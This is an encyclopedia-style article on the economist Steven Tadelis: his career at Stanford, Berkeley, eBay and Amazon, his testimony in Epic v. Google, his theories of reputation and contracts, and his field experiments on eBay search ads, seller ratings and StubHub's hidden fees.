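# Steven Tadelis: career and research, from game theory to online marketplaces

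## Education, university posts and work for companies

Steven Tadelis is an economist at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. He began as a theorist, building mathematical models of why a firm's reputation is worth money and why firms choose the contracts they do. In 2011 he took leave to work for eBay, and much of his research since then uses data that only companies hold, such as offers and counter-offers in millions of online negotiations. He later spent a year as a vice president at Amazon. He also testified for the video game company Epic Games in its antitrust case against Google.

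His original field was game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of his work concerns asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, such as a product's quality. This is common in online marketplaces. Someone buying a used camera from a stranger, for example, has little to go on beyond a few photographs, a description and the seller's past ratings.

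### From Haifa to Berkeley

Tadelis took a BA in economics at the University of Haifa and an MSc at the Technion, also in Haifa. ExpertFile's *Steven Tadelis*, a profile for journalists and others seeking an expert, has the fullest dated record of his career after that. He held a Sloan fellowship for his dissertation in 1995–96 and received his PhD from Harvard in 1997, according to RePEc's *Steven Tadelis*, an entry in a bibliographic database of economics. Stanford then hired him as an assistant professor. He stayed until 2005, spending 1999–2000 as a national fellow of the Hoover Institution, and published his main papers on reputation during his Stanford years.

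He moved to Haas in 2005 as an associate professor and was associate dean for strategic planning from 2006 to 2009. He became a full professor in 2015 and has held the Sarin Chair in Leadership and Strategy since 2018. The Econometric Society, the main body for mathematical and statistical economics, elected him a fellow in 2020.

Tadelis had begun to move from theory to empirical work before eBay hired him. In 2009 he, Patrick Bajari and Robert McMillan published a statistical study of auctions and negotiations in procurement. His working paper of March 2011 reported an experiment he had designed to separate two reasons people treat strangers well, concern for what the other person gets and concern for how they themselves look. Participants did care how they looked, and their partners seemed to expect it. eBay let him work at a larger scale, with customers who were spending their own money.

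### Work for eBay and Amazon

Other economists had already gone to work for technology companies. BenefitsPRO (2014) traced the practice to Hal Varian, also a Berkeley professor, who started consulting for Google in 2002 and became its chief economist in 2007. Preston McAfee joined Yahoo that year and Susan Athey began consulting for Microsoft. Bajari, Tadelis's co-author, has led Amazon's economists since 2010. Tadelis told BenefitsPRO that technology companies had been recruiting at the American Economic Association's annual meeting for only four or five years.

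eBay Research Labs brought him in as Senior Director and Distinguished Economist, from August 2011 to August 2013 by the dates that Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou, has for him. His job was to hire and lead a team of economists. They worked on matching buyers with sellers, on trust and safety, on pricing, and on what the company's advertising was really worth to it. Most of this is market design, the choice of a market's rules, such as how goods are ranked, priced and matched to buyers.

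The team was small for a company of that size. According to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Economists Mine Behavioral Data to Improve the Marketplace*, it had four full-time economists, who could use the records of 100 million users and 400 million active listings. eBay was then looking for a one-year postdoctoral researcher to join them. Matt Backus had taken a similar post after finishing his doctorate in 2012. Hovis (2014), in *Researcher uses eBay experience to study consumer behavior*, reported that Backus was drawn by the amount of data and the chance to test his theories on a working market. He left for an assistant professorship and continued to write with Tadelis. Their 2019 and 2020 papers both draw on millions of eBay negotiations.

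Tadelis tells a story about how he came to run experiments at eBay. The company was spending around a billion dollars a year on marketing and had hired a consulting firm to measure the returns. A director asked the economists to check the firm's method. On a phone call, Tadelis asked how the consultants would separate sales caused by the advertisements from sales that would have happened anyway. They answered with jargon about proprietary functions, and then with Lagrange multipliers. Tadelis used to teach this technique for finding the best choice under constraints, so he asked what they were maximising and what the constraints were. After a pause, the head of the firm told him the line was breaking up and asked if he was driving, although Tadelis was on a landline.

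Tadelis proposed a field experiment instead, in which real customers, sellers or regions are randomly assigned to different treatments in the course of ordinary business. Managers refused at first and agreed only after a marketing team had stopped buying some search advertisements for its own reasons, which let the economists compare results before and after. This led to the advertising study that made him known outside theory. The story comes only from Tadelis, and it flatters him. Still, it shows what a theorist could contribute at a company, because although his software was no better than the consultants', he understood their terms and knew which question the method had to answer.

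He has since argued more broadly, in an interview with Delphina, that AI complements people with deep knowledge and critical judgement. He predicted that it will therefore widen the gap between them and everyone else using the same tools, provided skill remains an important input.

Tadelis was Vice President of Economics and Market Design at Amazon from July 2016 to August 2017. Much less is public about this job. On his page at CEPR, a European network of economists, he writes only that he applied economic research tools to "a variety of product and business applications", alongside technologists, machine learning scientists and business leaders. According to his profile at Analysis Group, a consulting firm, he also guided economic analyses for decisions across Amazon. Several of his papers selected by ExpertFile openly use eBay data, but none identifies Amazon as its data source. Outsiders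 therefore cannot judge his influence on Amazon's prices or rankings.

Tadelis's co-authors changed with his research topics. He worked with Jonathan Levin on profit sharing in professional partnerships and with Bajari on procurement contracts. At eBay he wrote with Tom Blake and Chris Nosko, and worked with Backus, Blake and Brad Larsen on bargaining. He later wrote a chapter on AI with the auction theorist Paul Milgrom and a study of Meta's advertisers with a group that included Daniel Deisenroth and Nils Wernerfelt.

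| Period | Main collaborators | Shared subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Haas, before and alongside eBay | Levin, Bajari | Partnerships, procurement contracts |
| eBay, and papers from its data | Blake, Nosko, Backus, Larsen | Advertising, seller quality, bargaining |
| After Amazon | Milgrom | AI in market design |
| 2020s | Deisenroth, Wernerfelt | Digital advertising and privacy rules |

### Consulting and *Epic v. Google*

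Tadelis also sells his expertise as an academic affiliate of Charles River Associates, a firm that supplies economic experts for lawsuits. Analysis Group, which does similar work, offers his services to its clients too. According to Charles River Associates' *Steven Tadelis*, he has testified before juries several times and advises start-up marketplaces on pricing, trust and market design. Analysis Group says that both regulators and technology companies have hired him, but does not name them. In 2018 he spoke on two panels at the US Federal Trade Commission's hearings on competition. He also sits on a committee of the Luohan Academy. Luohan Academy's *Steve Tadelis* page lists the academy's address as a business park of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba. One of his papers studies Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace.

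His best documented case is *Epic v. Google*. Epic put its game Fortnite on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, in April 2020. Google required Epic to use Google's billing system and to hand over 30% of what players spent inside the game. That August, Epic quietly released an update that let players pay it directly. Google removed the game, and Epic sued the same day, seeking an injunction but no damages. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in his *Order re Google’s Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law*.

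Tadelis testified on 28 November 2023. Another economist, Douglas Bernheim, had covered Google's power over app distribution, and Tadelis covered payments. Courthouse News reported his central claim that Google Play Billing was a "coercive tie", meaning that developers who wanted the store also had to take a billing system they would have preferred not to use. Without the tie, he said, developers could use other payment services for 8 or 9%, and part of the saving would reach users as lower prices.

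Judge Donato interrupted him to ask why users would pay any less for an app if Google dropped all its fees. Tadelis replied that if a pancake restaurant's ingredients became cheaper, the owner could leave prices unchanged and keep the savings, but could earn even more by cutting prices somewhat and selling more pancakes.

The answer is sound for pancakes and shakier for apps, as the standard model of a seller with some power over its price makes clear. Let a developer charge price p, sell q(p) units, pay Google a share t of each sale and bear a cost c per unit. Its profit is

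[(1 − t)p − c] × q(p).

When c, the cost of supplying one more unit, is zero, the fee takes the same fraction of profit at every price, so the best price with a 30% fee is still the best with a 10% fee. When c is above zero, the developer prices as if each unit cost c/(1 − t), where t is the fee. If c is $1, cutting the fee from 30% to 10% lowers that figure from about $1.43 to $1.11, and the price falls too. Pancakes need flour and eggs, but one more costume for a Fortnite character costs almost nothing to supply, so the judge had found the weak point in the simple argument that lower fees reduce prices. Lower fees could still help users by drawing in new developers or letting existing ones give a discount to anyone who pays through a cheaper system.

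Google's lawyer, Kyle Mach, pointed out that the payment companies in Tadelis's chart only processed payments, whereas Google also distributed the apps, and that the chart left out Apple and Samsung, which run stores and charge 30%. Tadelis conceded that if the tie disappeared, Google would receive nothing for distribution. Mach suggested that Google might then start charging for things it now gives away.

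On 11 December 2023 the jury of nine found unanimously for Epic. It decided that Google had unlawfully tied its store to its billing system and held monopolies in both app distribution and in-app billing for Android. Donato later upheld the verdict. The jury's findings don't measure how much of a lower fee would be passed on to users.

*Statement of Steven Tadelis on Behalf of Epic Games, Inc* (Tadelis, 2024), filed that April, addressed the remedy and criticised User Choice Billing, a programme that let some developers offer a second payment system alongside Google's. Google cut its fee by 4 percentage points when the user chose the alternative, but processing a payment cost between 4 and 6%, so the developer saved nothing or lost money. Tadelis wrote that Google's own analysis had put the discount well below the level that would make dropping its billing worthwhile. No more than about 80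 of Android's millions of developers had joined by May 2023, which fits his reading, although the programme was about a year old and excluded games.

He backed an injunction that would let developers do without Google's billing altogether and tell users about cheaper ways to pay. It also capped Google's fee on sales through other systems at Google's ordinary fee minus its average total cost of handling a transaction. If the ordinary fee were 30% and the cost 6%, for example, Google could take at most 24% of a sale that someone else processed. The cap was meant to let any rival at least as efficient as Google compete.

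Google's economist responded in May. In *Statement of Dr. Gregory K. Leonard*, Leonard (2024) described the formula as a price floor. The gap between the two fees is in effect the price of Google's billing, he argued, and the injunction would forbid Google to lower it. He objected most to the use of total cost. PayPal and Stripe already own payment systems, so they have the same fixed costs whether or not they serve Android apps. A firm with variable costs of 2.5% gains from entering at any price above 2.5%, and a floor at total cost would protect it from price cuts it could survive. Leonard also warned that the court might get the figure wrong. If it set the cost at 6% when the actual cost was 4%, Google might raise its ordinary fee from 15% to 17% or stop accepting the most expensive forms of payment.

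Much of this dispute is about what counts as a payment cost. Tadelis relied on a worldwide figure of 5.6% from a Google document. Leonard pointed out that this included gift cards and charges to phone bills, which partly pay for marketing and other services. Without them, the figure was 2.6%, or 3.0% in the United States. With a 4-point discount, a developer who pays what Google pays would lose 1.6 points if the cost is 5.6%, but gain 1 point if it is 3.0%. Leonard's correction weakens the claim that no developer could gain from the programme, but it does not explain why so few joined. It also does not address the other half of the complaint, that everyone in the programme still had to install Google's billing.

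Tadelis had also warned that freeing payments would achieve little while Google controlled distribution, because Google could rebuild the tie through its fees. Donato's injunction of October 2024 addressed distribution directly, ordering Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and open its catalogue of apps to them. Google and Epic then tried to settle on milder terms. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist appointed by the court, found that some of their proposed changes lacked the evidence the court had asked for, according to MLex's *Epic, Google settlement changes not backed 'by evidence,' US judge's expert says* (2026). She doubted that the deal would let competitors overcome Google's head start in users and apps "in a timely manner", as quoted in Tsai's *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (2026).

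The two companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, which left in force the original injunction, covering only the United States. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* that rival stores would start on 22 July and that each would pay Google $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. Donato asked for monthly reports on the three-year order, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

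The judge soon found fault with Google's compliance. At a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got physical shops, including Walmart. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reported that the judge gave Google a week to remove the extra taps and warning screens in front of rival stores. At trial, Tadelis had similarly argued that added steps made buying through a website a poor substitute for buying inside an app. By 1 October, rival stores had arrived in Google Play and developers had new billing options, as Liu and Gedlu (2026) wrote in *Challengers Approach* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

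## Theory of reputation and contracts, and the textbook

In his early research, Tadelis studied why buyers trust a seller whose quality they cannot check. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the field, trace the buyer's problem to two sources. A chef may lack talent, which economists call hidden information, or may have talent but buy cheap ingredients, which they call hidden action. Reputation is what buyers infer about both from the seller's record, which may be tied to a business name or, as on eBay, to an online feedback score. Tadelis first studied talent alone and later added effort.

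### Why a business name has a price

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modeled firms whose only asset is their name. Good firms succeed more often than bad ones, but clients cannot tell them apart. Clients pay in advance, so the fee depends on the name's record. Each period, the job succeeds or fails, and the result becomes a permanent part of that record. An owner can keep the name, replace it with a new one at no cost, or sell it without clients ever finding out.

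Names must be traded in such a market. If they weren't, every name with a past success would belong to the firm that earned it, and clients would pay that firm more than an unknown one because good firms succeed more often. A newcomer would then want to buy the name to collect the higher fee, and a retiring owner, with no further use for it, would sell it at any positive price.

An invented example, simpler than the model, illustrates this. Half of all firms are good and succeed in 90% of jobs, and half are bad and succeed in 50%. A client who knows nothing about a firm expects success 70% of the time. If 100 firms do one job each, 45 good ones and 25 bad ones succeed, so the chance that a firm with one success is good rises from 0.50 to 45/70, or 0.64. Its expected success rate is (45 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5)/70 = 0.757. If a successful job is worth $100 to the client and a failed one nothing,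 competing clients will pay about $75.70 for the firm with a record and $70 for the one without, so the name earns its owner about $5.70 more per job.

Now suppose owners sell a quarter of these names to newcomers who are no better than average. Clients can't tell which names have changed hands, so they expect 0.75 × 0.757 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.743 from all of them, and the premium falls by a quarter, to $4.30. The name still has extra value, so a retiring owner can sell it.

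The example leaves out firms that fail and then start again under new names. If 30 such firms join 100 newcomers, only 55 of the 130 are good, and the expected success rate of a firm with an unknown name falls to 0.669. When firms can change names freely, every newcomer looks a little worse and a good record becomes more valuable.

Economists had modelled the sale of reputations before Tadelis. In David Kreps's 1990 account, a name keeps its value because each owner expects to pass it on to the next. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, point out that this approach cannot rule out a name being worthless simply because everyone expects it to be. In Tadelis's model, names have value because they carry information about ability, and they keep that value even in an economy with a known final date.

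Tadelis proved that the model has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. An equilibrium is a situation in which everyone is content with their choice given everyone else's. Good firms have a reason to bid for good names, since they are more likely to keep the record clean. But as Hakenes and Peitz explain, a good newcomer can build a reputation alone and a bad one can't, so the bad one has more use for somebody else's.

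A rough version of the argument shows why good firms cannot be the only buyers of names. It assumes that owners work for two years and trade only names with a single success. Suppose only good firms bought these names. If a client meets a firm with a success followed by a failure, the owner who earned the success has retired, so the present owner must have bought the name a year ago and must be good. The failure therefore does not hurt that owner's reputation. In the example, a good newcomer who does not buy a name still has a 90% chance of a success in its first year, while a bad one has only a 50% chance. The bad firm gains more from buying and will pay more, which contradicts the supposition that only good firms buy.

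Names are still informative. In the companion model of *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), Tadelis found that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

### What a market in names does to effort

Owners in the 1999 model cannot affect their success rate. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis 2002) lets some of them choose how hard to work. Good owners succeed at a fixed rate, and opportunistic owners can match it if they work hard, which they would rather avoid. A young opportunist has a reason to work hard because success this year brings higher fees next year, but one about to retire has no such reason.

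A market in names gives the older owner a reason too. Write w(S) for the fee that a firm with a success can charge and w(N) for the fee under a new name. A young owner who succeeds collects the difference, w(S) − w(N), in the following year. An old owner who succeeds sells the name to someone who will collect that same difference, so competition among buyers pushes the price up to w(S) − w(N) as well. In Tadelis's model, both choose the effort e at which a little more work costs as much as it brings in:

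c′(e) = P × [w(S) − w(N)].

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort and P is the success rate at full effort. The owner's age does not appear, which is why Tadelis called incentives "ageless". The result requires a next generation of buyers, so owners in the economy's last period have no reason to work.

When clients don't observe sales of business names, the sales reward retiring owners but reduce the reward for young ones. In the invented example, the premium fell from $5.70 to $4.30, so a young owner gains about a quarter less from success, while a retiring owner gains $4.30 instead of nothing. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers, but Tadelis showed that society can be worse off when clients observe the sales. In the working-paper version of *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, he warned that the market in names can collapse once changes of owner become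 public.

That is an uncomfortable conclusion, since it suggests that customers may do better if nobody tells them who now runs the business. Other theorists have attacked it from several directions. Filipovich (2000) studied economies with a finite number of generations and found that trade in names did not improve what buyers got and could make it worse. (He thanked Tadelis, his discussant at a Boston conference, for catching a mistake in an earlier version.)

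Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, again left out effort and added a cost of entering business. In their model, the right to sell a name only delays an owner's reward. The fees owners earn while working fall by as much as the sale later brings in, and since people prefer money sooner, everyone loses and fewer firms enter. When entry is expensive, banning the sale of names makes society better off. This gives some support to American law, which forbids selling a trademark separately from its business, while the international TRIPS agreement allows it. Marvel and Ye concede that the prospect of a sale could make owners work harder, a possibility their model leaves out. They disagree with Tadelis partly about whether quality comes from talent or from work, and the answer probably differs between occupations such as surgery and house painting.

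The secrecy of name sales is the weaker part of his account. Hakenes and Peitz considered the sale of a German doctor's practice, where patients will almost certainly notice a new doctor. Privately insured patients pay more and switch doctors more readily. Good doctors bid more for a practice with many such patients because they can keep them, while bad doctors would soon lose them. Good buyers therefore end up with good practices, the reverse of Tadelis's result. The main difference is that only a practice's own patients know its quality, whereas in Tadelis's model the whole market can see a name's record. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also found that names can sell even when consumers observe the sale, and that competent firms can distinguish themselves by buying valuable names.

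*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) describes a third pattern. Competent newcomers tend to buy average names and build them up, while inept ones buy either poor names or excellent ones, which they then run down. Wolitzky (2024) tells MIT students in *Lecture 10* that this line of work, which he dates from Tadelis's 1999 paper, is important for understanding the value of brands.

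There is little evidence from real firms, as Bar-Isaac and Tadelis acknowledged. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2010) studied residential plumbers and confirmed that firms with poor records tend to conceal them. This supports the assumption that owners abandon bad names, but it provides little evidence about who buys the good ones, which is where the theories disagree.

### Contracts for work that will change

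A buyer who cannot rely on reputation may turn to a contract, but contracts for large projects rarely cover everything that could happen. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) examines private construction, where two simple kinds of contract are common. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee.

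Much of the earlier theory had treated the builder's private knowledge of its own costs as the buyer's main difficulty. Bajari and Tadelis focused on what neither side knows at the start, such as whether the ground under the foundations is wet or a laboratory will need different wiring. Under a fixed-price contract, every change requires a new price. The buyer can't easily bring in another builder halfway through, and the two sides haggle while work stops. Under a cost-plus contract, the existing formula covers the change, so work continues, but the builder has little reason to keep costs down.

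As a hypothetical example, suppose a fixed price would lead the builder to save $500,000 on a $10 million job, but each change under that contract would waste $50,000 in delay and argument. If changes under a cost-plus contract waste nothing, the fixed price is the better choice only if there are fewer than ten changes.

The buyer can also pay architects for more detailed plans to reduce later changes. For a warehouse, complete plans are cheap, so the buyer orders them and fixes the price. For a research hospital, detailed plans would be very expensive and still miss things, so it makes sense to start with rougher plans and reimburse costs. The project's complexity determines both how much the buyer specifies and how it pays. An earlier draft, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, applies the same reasoning to whether a firm should make something or buy it.

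The theory depends on changes being expensive. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) set out to measure their cost, using highway paving contracts from the California Department of Transportation. The department estimates how much of each item, such as asphalt, a job will need. Contractors bid a unit price for each item, and the lowest total wins. The state's final payment can differ from the winning bid because actual quantities differ from the estimates and the two sides negotiate over extra work.

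No account book has a line for the cost of disruption and dispute, so the economists inferred it from the bids. Roughly speaking, a contractor's bid is

cost of the planned work + expected cost of changes − expected payment for changes + markup.

If a contractor expects to be paid $100,000 for changes that cost it $100,000, its bid stays the same. If the changes also cause delays and disputes that cost it $50,000, it has to bid $50,000 more to break even. The study first used regressions, which showed that bids moved with the changes that later occurred. It then fitted a structural model, a set of equations for how a profit-seeking firm would bid against its rivals, to separate the cost of changes from the markup.

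Adapting the contracts cost between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, or $750,000 to $1.4 million on a $10 million road. Bajari and colleagues found that markups were much smaller. In these contracts, the state therefore had more to gain from better plans and easier changes than from increasing competition among bidders, the usual concern of public buyers.

The estimate relies on contractors foreseeing the changes reasonably well and bidding as the model assumes. It also covers only half of the theory, because the state awarded all these jobs by competitive bidding on unit prices. The data show that changes are costly under such contracts, but they cannot show that the roads would have been cheaper under cost-plus contracts.

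### Why professionals form partnerships

With Jonathan Levin, Tadelis applied the problem of hidden quality to the way firms hire. In their 2005 theory, a corporation's owners want to maximise total profit, while partners who share profits equally want to maximise their average income. In an invented example, a law firm has ten partners who earn $300,000 each, and a candidate would bring in $200,000 for a salary of $150,000. A corporation would hire the candidate and make $50,000. Equal partners would refuse, because their average income would drop to about $291,000. Where clients can judge lawyers well, this selectiveness only turns away useful people. Where they can't, a corporation is tempted to hire weak staff because clients won't notice, so a partnership's higher hiring standard reassures clients. This would explain why partnerships are common in law, accounting, medicine and consulting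 and scarce elsewhere. It also fits the practice of dismissing juniors who don't make partner. However, the top partners subsidise the rest and may leave for a corporation that pays them what they bring in. Levin and Tadelis suggested that non-compete clauses help keep them from leaving.

### The textbook

Tadelis (2013) wrote *Game Theory* for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. The 416-page book, published by Princeton University Press, starts with one person making one decision, then adds uncertainty and time. The second part introduces other players, in games where everyone moves at once and knows everyone's payoffs. The book then covers games that unfold over several moves, followed by games in which players lack information about each other. It ends with signalling and reputation, which Tadelis used in his own early papers.

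Tadelis first asks how much can be predicted from rationality alone, while many courses move quickly to Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others'. In a guessing game, for example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no sensible player goes above 67. If everyone knows that everyone is sensible, nobody goes above 45 either, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Economists call the choices that remain after this process rationalizable. In most games many choices remain, and Nash equilibrium requires the further assumption that players correctly predict what the others will do.

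Many of the exercises describe a situation in ordinary words, which students must model as a game before solving it. Teachers get all the solutions, and students get some.

The publisher chose which economists to quote on the cover of *Game Theory*, so their praise is a better guide to the book's level than to its faults. Matthew Jackson places it between most undergraduate texts, which are less detailed, and the more technical books for doctoral students. Luca Anderlini of Georgetown, who teaches from it, says it suits fourth-year undergraduates and that he can follow it in his teaching with almost no changes. Another endorsement, quoted by a bookseller, singles out the book's serious treatment of decision theory as novel.

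Tadelis's other book, written with Chiaki Hara and Ilya Segal, is the solutions manual to *Microeconomic Theory*, the standard doctoral text by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green.

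## Experiments inside eBay and other companies

In his early theories, Tadelis assumed that buyers draw sensible conclusions from what they can see. At companies, he could use field experiments to check what buyers do. The best known of these tested eBay's own advertising.

### Search advertising at eBay

Search engines sell ads that appear beside their unpaid results. Companies bid for the words that bring up an ad and pay when someone clicks on it. eBay's software bid on close to 100 million combinations of words, including the company's own name. Managers believed these ads produced about 5% of sales and earned back $1.50 for every dollar spent. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) showed that both figures were far too high.

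The mistake was to assume that a click on an ad caused the sale that followed. Someone who searches for a used guitar and clicks on eBay's ad already wants a guitar. Suppose 1,000 people click, 100 of them buy, and 93 of those buyers would have found eBay anyway. eBay would credit the ad with 100 sales, but the ad caused only seven. More people also shop before Christmas, so eBay pays for more clicks and makes more sales then, even if the ads have no effect.

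The first evidence came in March 2012, when eBay's marketing team was renegotiating terms with Yahoo and Microsoft. The team stopped buying ads there on searches for "eBay" but kept buying them on Google. This gave the economists a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some and not others. In an appendix, Blake and colleagues report that clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6%. But clicks from Google also fell over the same weeks, and once the economists allowed for that, the loss was about half a percent. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link below it. Tadelis compares such ads to a restaurant handing out coupons to people who are already inside.

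The effect of ads was harder to predict for searches like "guitar" or "studio microphone", because without an ad eBay might not appear on the first page. For about two months in 2012, the economists switched off these ads in roughly 30% of the 210 US media markets, chosen at random. They compared the change in sales there with the change in markets where the ads continued.

Sales fell by a little over half a percent, about a tenth of what managers had expected, and the difference was small enough to be chance. For each dollar spent on the ads, eBay got back about 37 cents in revenue, a return of −63%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of returns that fit the data, runs from −124% to −3%. A return of −100% would mean that the ads brought in nothing, and 0% that they paid for themselves. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a weak effect from none, but it makes it unlikely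 that the ads broke even. The ordinary correlation between spending and sales would have put the return above 4,000%, and adjusting for region and time of year would only have lowered that to about 1,600%. (Tadelis (2023), in *Targeted Digital Advertising*, a set of slides, put the loss at 80%. The published estimate is 63%.)

The effect of the ads varied between customers. People who were new to eBay or seldom used it bought more when they saw the ads, presumably because they learned that eBay sold what they were looking for. Regular customers already knew this, and their purchases did not change. But they also clicked on the ads, and eBay spent most of the money on them. According to Tadelis, the company's president cut the search budget by $100 million a year.

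Because almost everyone had heard of eBay, its results might not apply to lesser-known companies. Decio Coviello, Uri Gneezy and Lorenz Goette ran a similar experiment with Edmunds.com, a much less famous car-shopping site, and published it in 2017. When Edmunds stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, it lost more than half of the traffic the ads had brought. Andrey Simonov, Nosko and Justin Rao then studied thousands of brands on Microsoft's Bing (2018). If no competitor was advertising on a brand's name, the brand's own ad raised its clicks by only 1 to 4%, and by less for bigger brands. If competitors were advertising and the brand was not, the competitors took 18 to 42% of its clicks.

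So eBay's result for its own name does not apply to every company, and a firm whose rivals bid on its name may have to pay to keep its own customers. These later experiments do little to undermine the regional test, because they concern searches for a brand's name and mostly measure clicks. Tadelis thinks ads on ordinary words probably work much better for small firms, since few people know them, but in his slides he calls the effect "very hard (impossible?) to measure". A small shop has too few sales to distinguish a difference of a few percent from normal variation. The eBay experiment also measured sales over weeks, so it could have missed customers whom the ads took longer to win.

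Google has responded to this research by saying that advertisers buy search ads because the ads work. eBay had also bought them for years on the assumption that they worked. Few companies ran their own tests, which Tadelis attributes to incentives. Search engines, advertising agencies and the firms that measure results all earn money when companies advertise, so none of them has much reason to look for waste.

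### Ratings and silent buyers

eBay also had a problem with its ratings. The site displayed the share of a seller's ratings that were positive, and nearly everyone looked excellent. The average was 99.3%, and at least half of sellers had a perfect 100%. Yet buyers complained to eBay far more often than they left negative ratings.

Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), argued that many unhappy buyers simply leave no rating. A negative one takes effort and can start an argument with the seller. They therefore divided a seller's positive ratings by all its sales and called the result the effective percent positive. Two invented sellers show how much this can change the picture:

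| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Ratings | 60 | 90 |
| Positive ratings | 59 | 88 |
| Percent positive | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Effective percent positive | 59% | 88% |

Seller A looks slightly better on the site but far worse on the new measure, because 40 of A's buyers left no rating and only 10 of B's did. If a fifth of those silent buyers were unhappy, A disappointed nine buyers in total and B four. If none were unhappy, A disappointed one and B two, which makes A the better seller. Other data are therefore needed to tell whether silence is a sign of dissatisfaction.

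Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers who had dealt with a seller with a high effective percent positive were more likely to buy on eBay again, from any seller. The measure averaged about 64% and distinguished between sellers whose ordinary scores were all close to 100%.

eBay cared whether buyers returned to the site, whichever seller they bought from. In Tadelis's theory of business names, the owner of the name bears the loss from a bad job. On eBay, much of the loss falls on other sellers, because a newcomer who has one bad purchase may conclude that eBay is unreliable and never come back. Economists call this an externality. The seller loses one customer, who might not have returned to that seller anyway, while thousands of other sellers lose a possible buyer. Sellers therefore take less care than would be good for the site, so eBay has a reason to step in.

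In a field experiment, eBay changed the search ranking for a random group of users so that sellers with a higher effective percent positive appeared further up. Those users were more likely to buy again in the following months than users who saw the ordinary ranking. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison, since people who choose good sellers for themselves may be more committed shoppers to begin with.

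Putting the measure into the ranking also meant that buyers didn't have to understand it. But this works best when sellers don't know about it, because a seller who knew could pester satisfied customers for ratings and rise in the results without improving the service. The share of buyers who leave no feedback may also vary by product, since few people bother to praise ordinary items such as phone cables.

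The Digitopoly blogger who praised the research in *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) had seen the paper presented two years earlier but could not write about it then because it came from eBay's laboratory. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) build on the research in *Learning from Online Ratings*. They start from the finding that unhappy buyers tend not to leave feedback, and ask how many sales it takes before ratings reveal what a seller is like.

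### Hidden fees at StubHub

StubHub, a ticket resale site that eBay then owned, charged buyers a fee of about 15% on top of the seller's price. From January 2014 it included this fee in every price it showed. Some competitors used drip pricing, showing a low price first and adding mandatory fees later in the purchase. In August 2015 StubHub tested whether it should do the same.

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment in which StubHub randomly split several million American visitors in half over about ten days. The fee was the same for both groups, but one saw it included in the price from the start and the other saw it only at checkout.

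Visitors who saw the fee late spent 20.6% more, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 23%. They were 14.1% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent 5.4% more. These two effects add up to 19.5%, so more expensive tickets account for 5.4/19.5, or about 28%, of the increase. This share is a minimum because hidden fees also lead some people to buy who would otherwise have bought nothing. These people tend to choose cheap seats, which lowers the average and hides some of the upgrading by other buyers.

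Someone willing to spend $100 might pick a ticket listed at $100 and discover at checkout that it costs $115. A shopper who still wanted to spend $100 would go back and look for one listed at about $87. Fewer than a quarter of the hidden-fee group went back, and many left. Of the people who reached the last step, 19% of the hidden-fee group completed the purchase, compared with 33% of those who had seen the full price from the start. But hidden fees brought so many more people to that step that StubHub still sold more.

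Visitors who had been to the site at least ten times were less affected, but even they spent 15% more when the fee came late. On 1 September StubHub began hiding fees from everybody, which let the economists check again whether people learn from experience. Over the next three months, people who had already bought with hidden fees during the experiment spent as much as buyers who were new to the practice.

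The experiment had two flaws in how it assigned users to groups. For the first half hour, StubHub put everyone who logged in into the hidden-fee group, and one combination of browser and operating system also skewed the split. The economists dropped those users, about a third of the traffic, and report that keeping them makes little difference to the results. An older StubHub test provides some support. In 2012 the company showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those games, although the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.076).

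A German cinema got a different result when it hid the surcharge for 3D films from some of its 34,000 online customers. More of those customers began a purchase, but more also gave up at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. StubHub's 21% is therefore a poor predictor of what another business would earn from hidden fees.

Sellers on StubHub also adapted to the switch by listing relatively more seats near the front and more often setting round prices, which buyers would now see without the fee.

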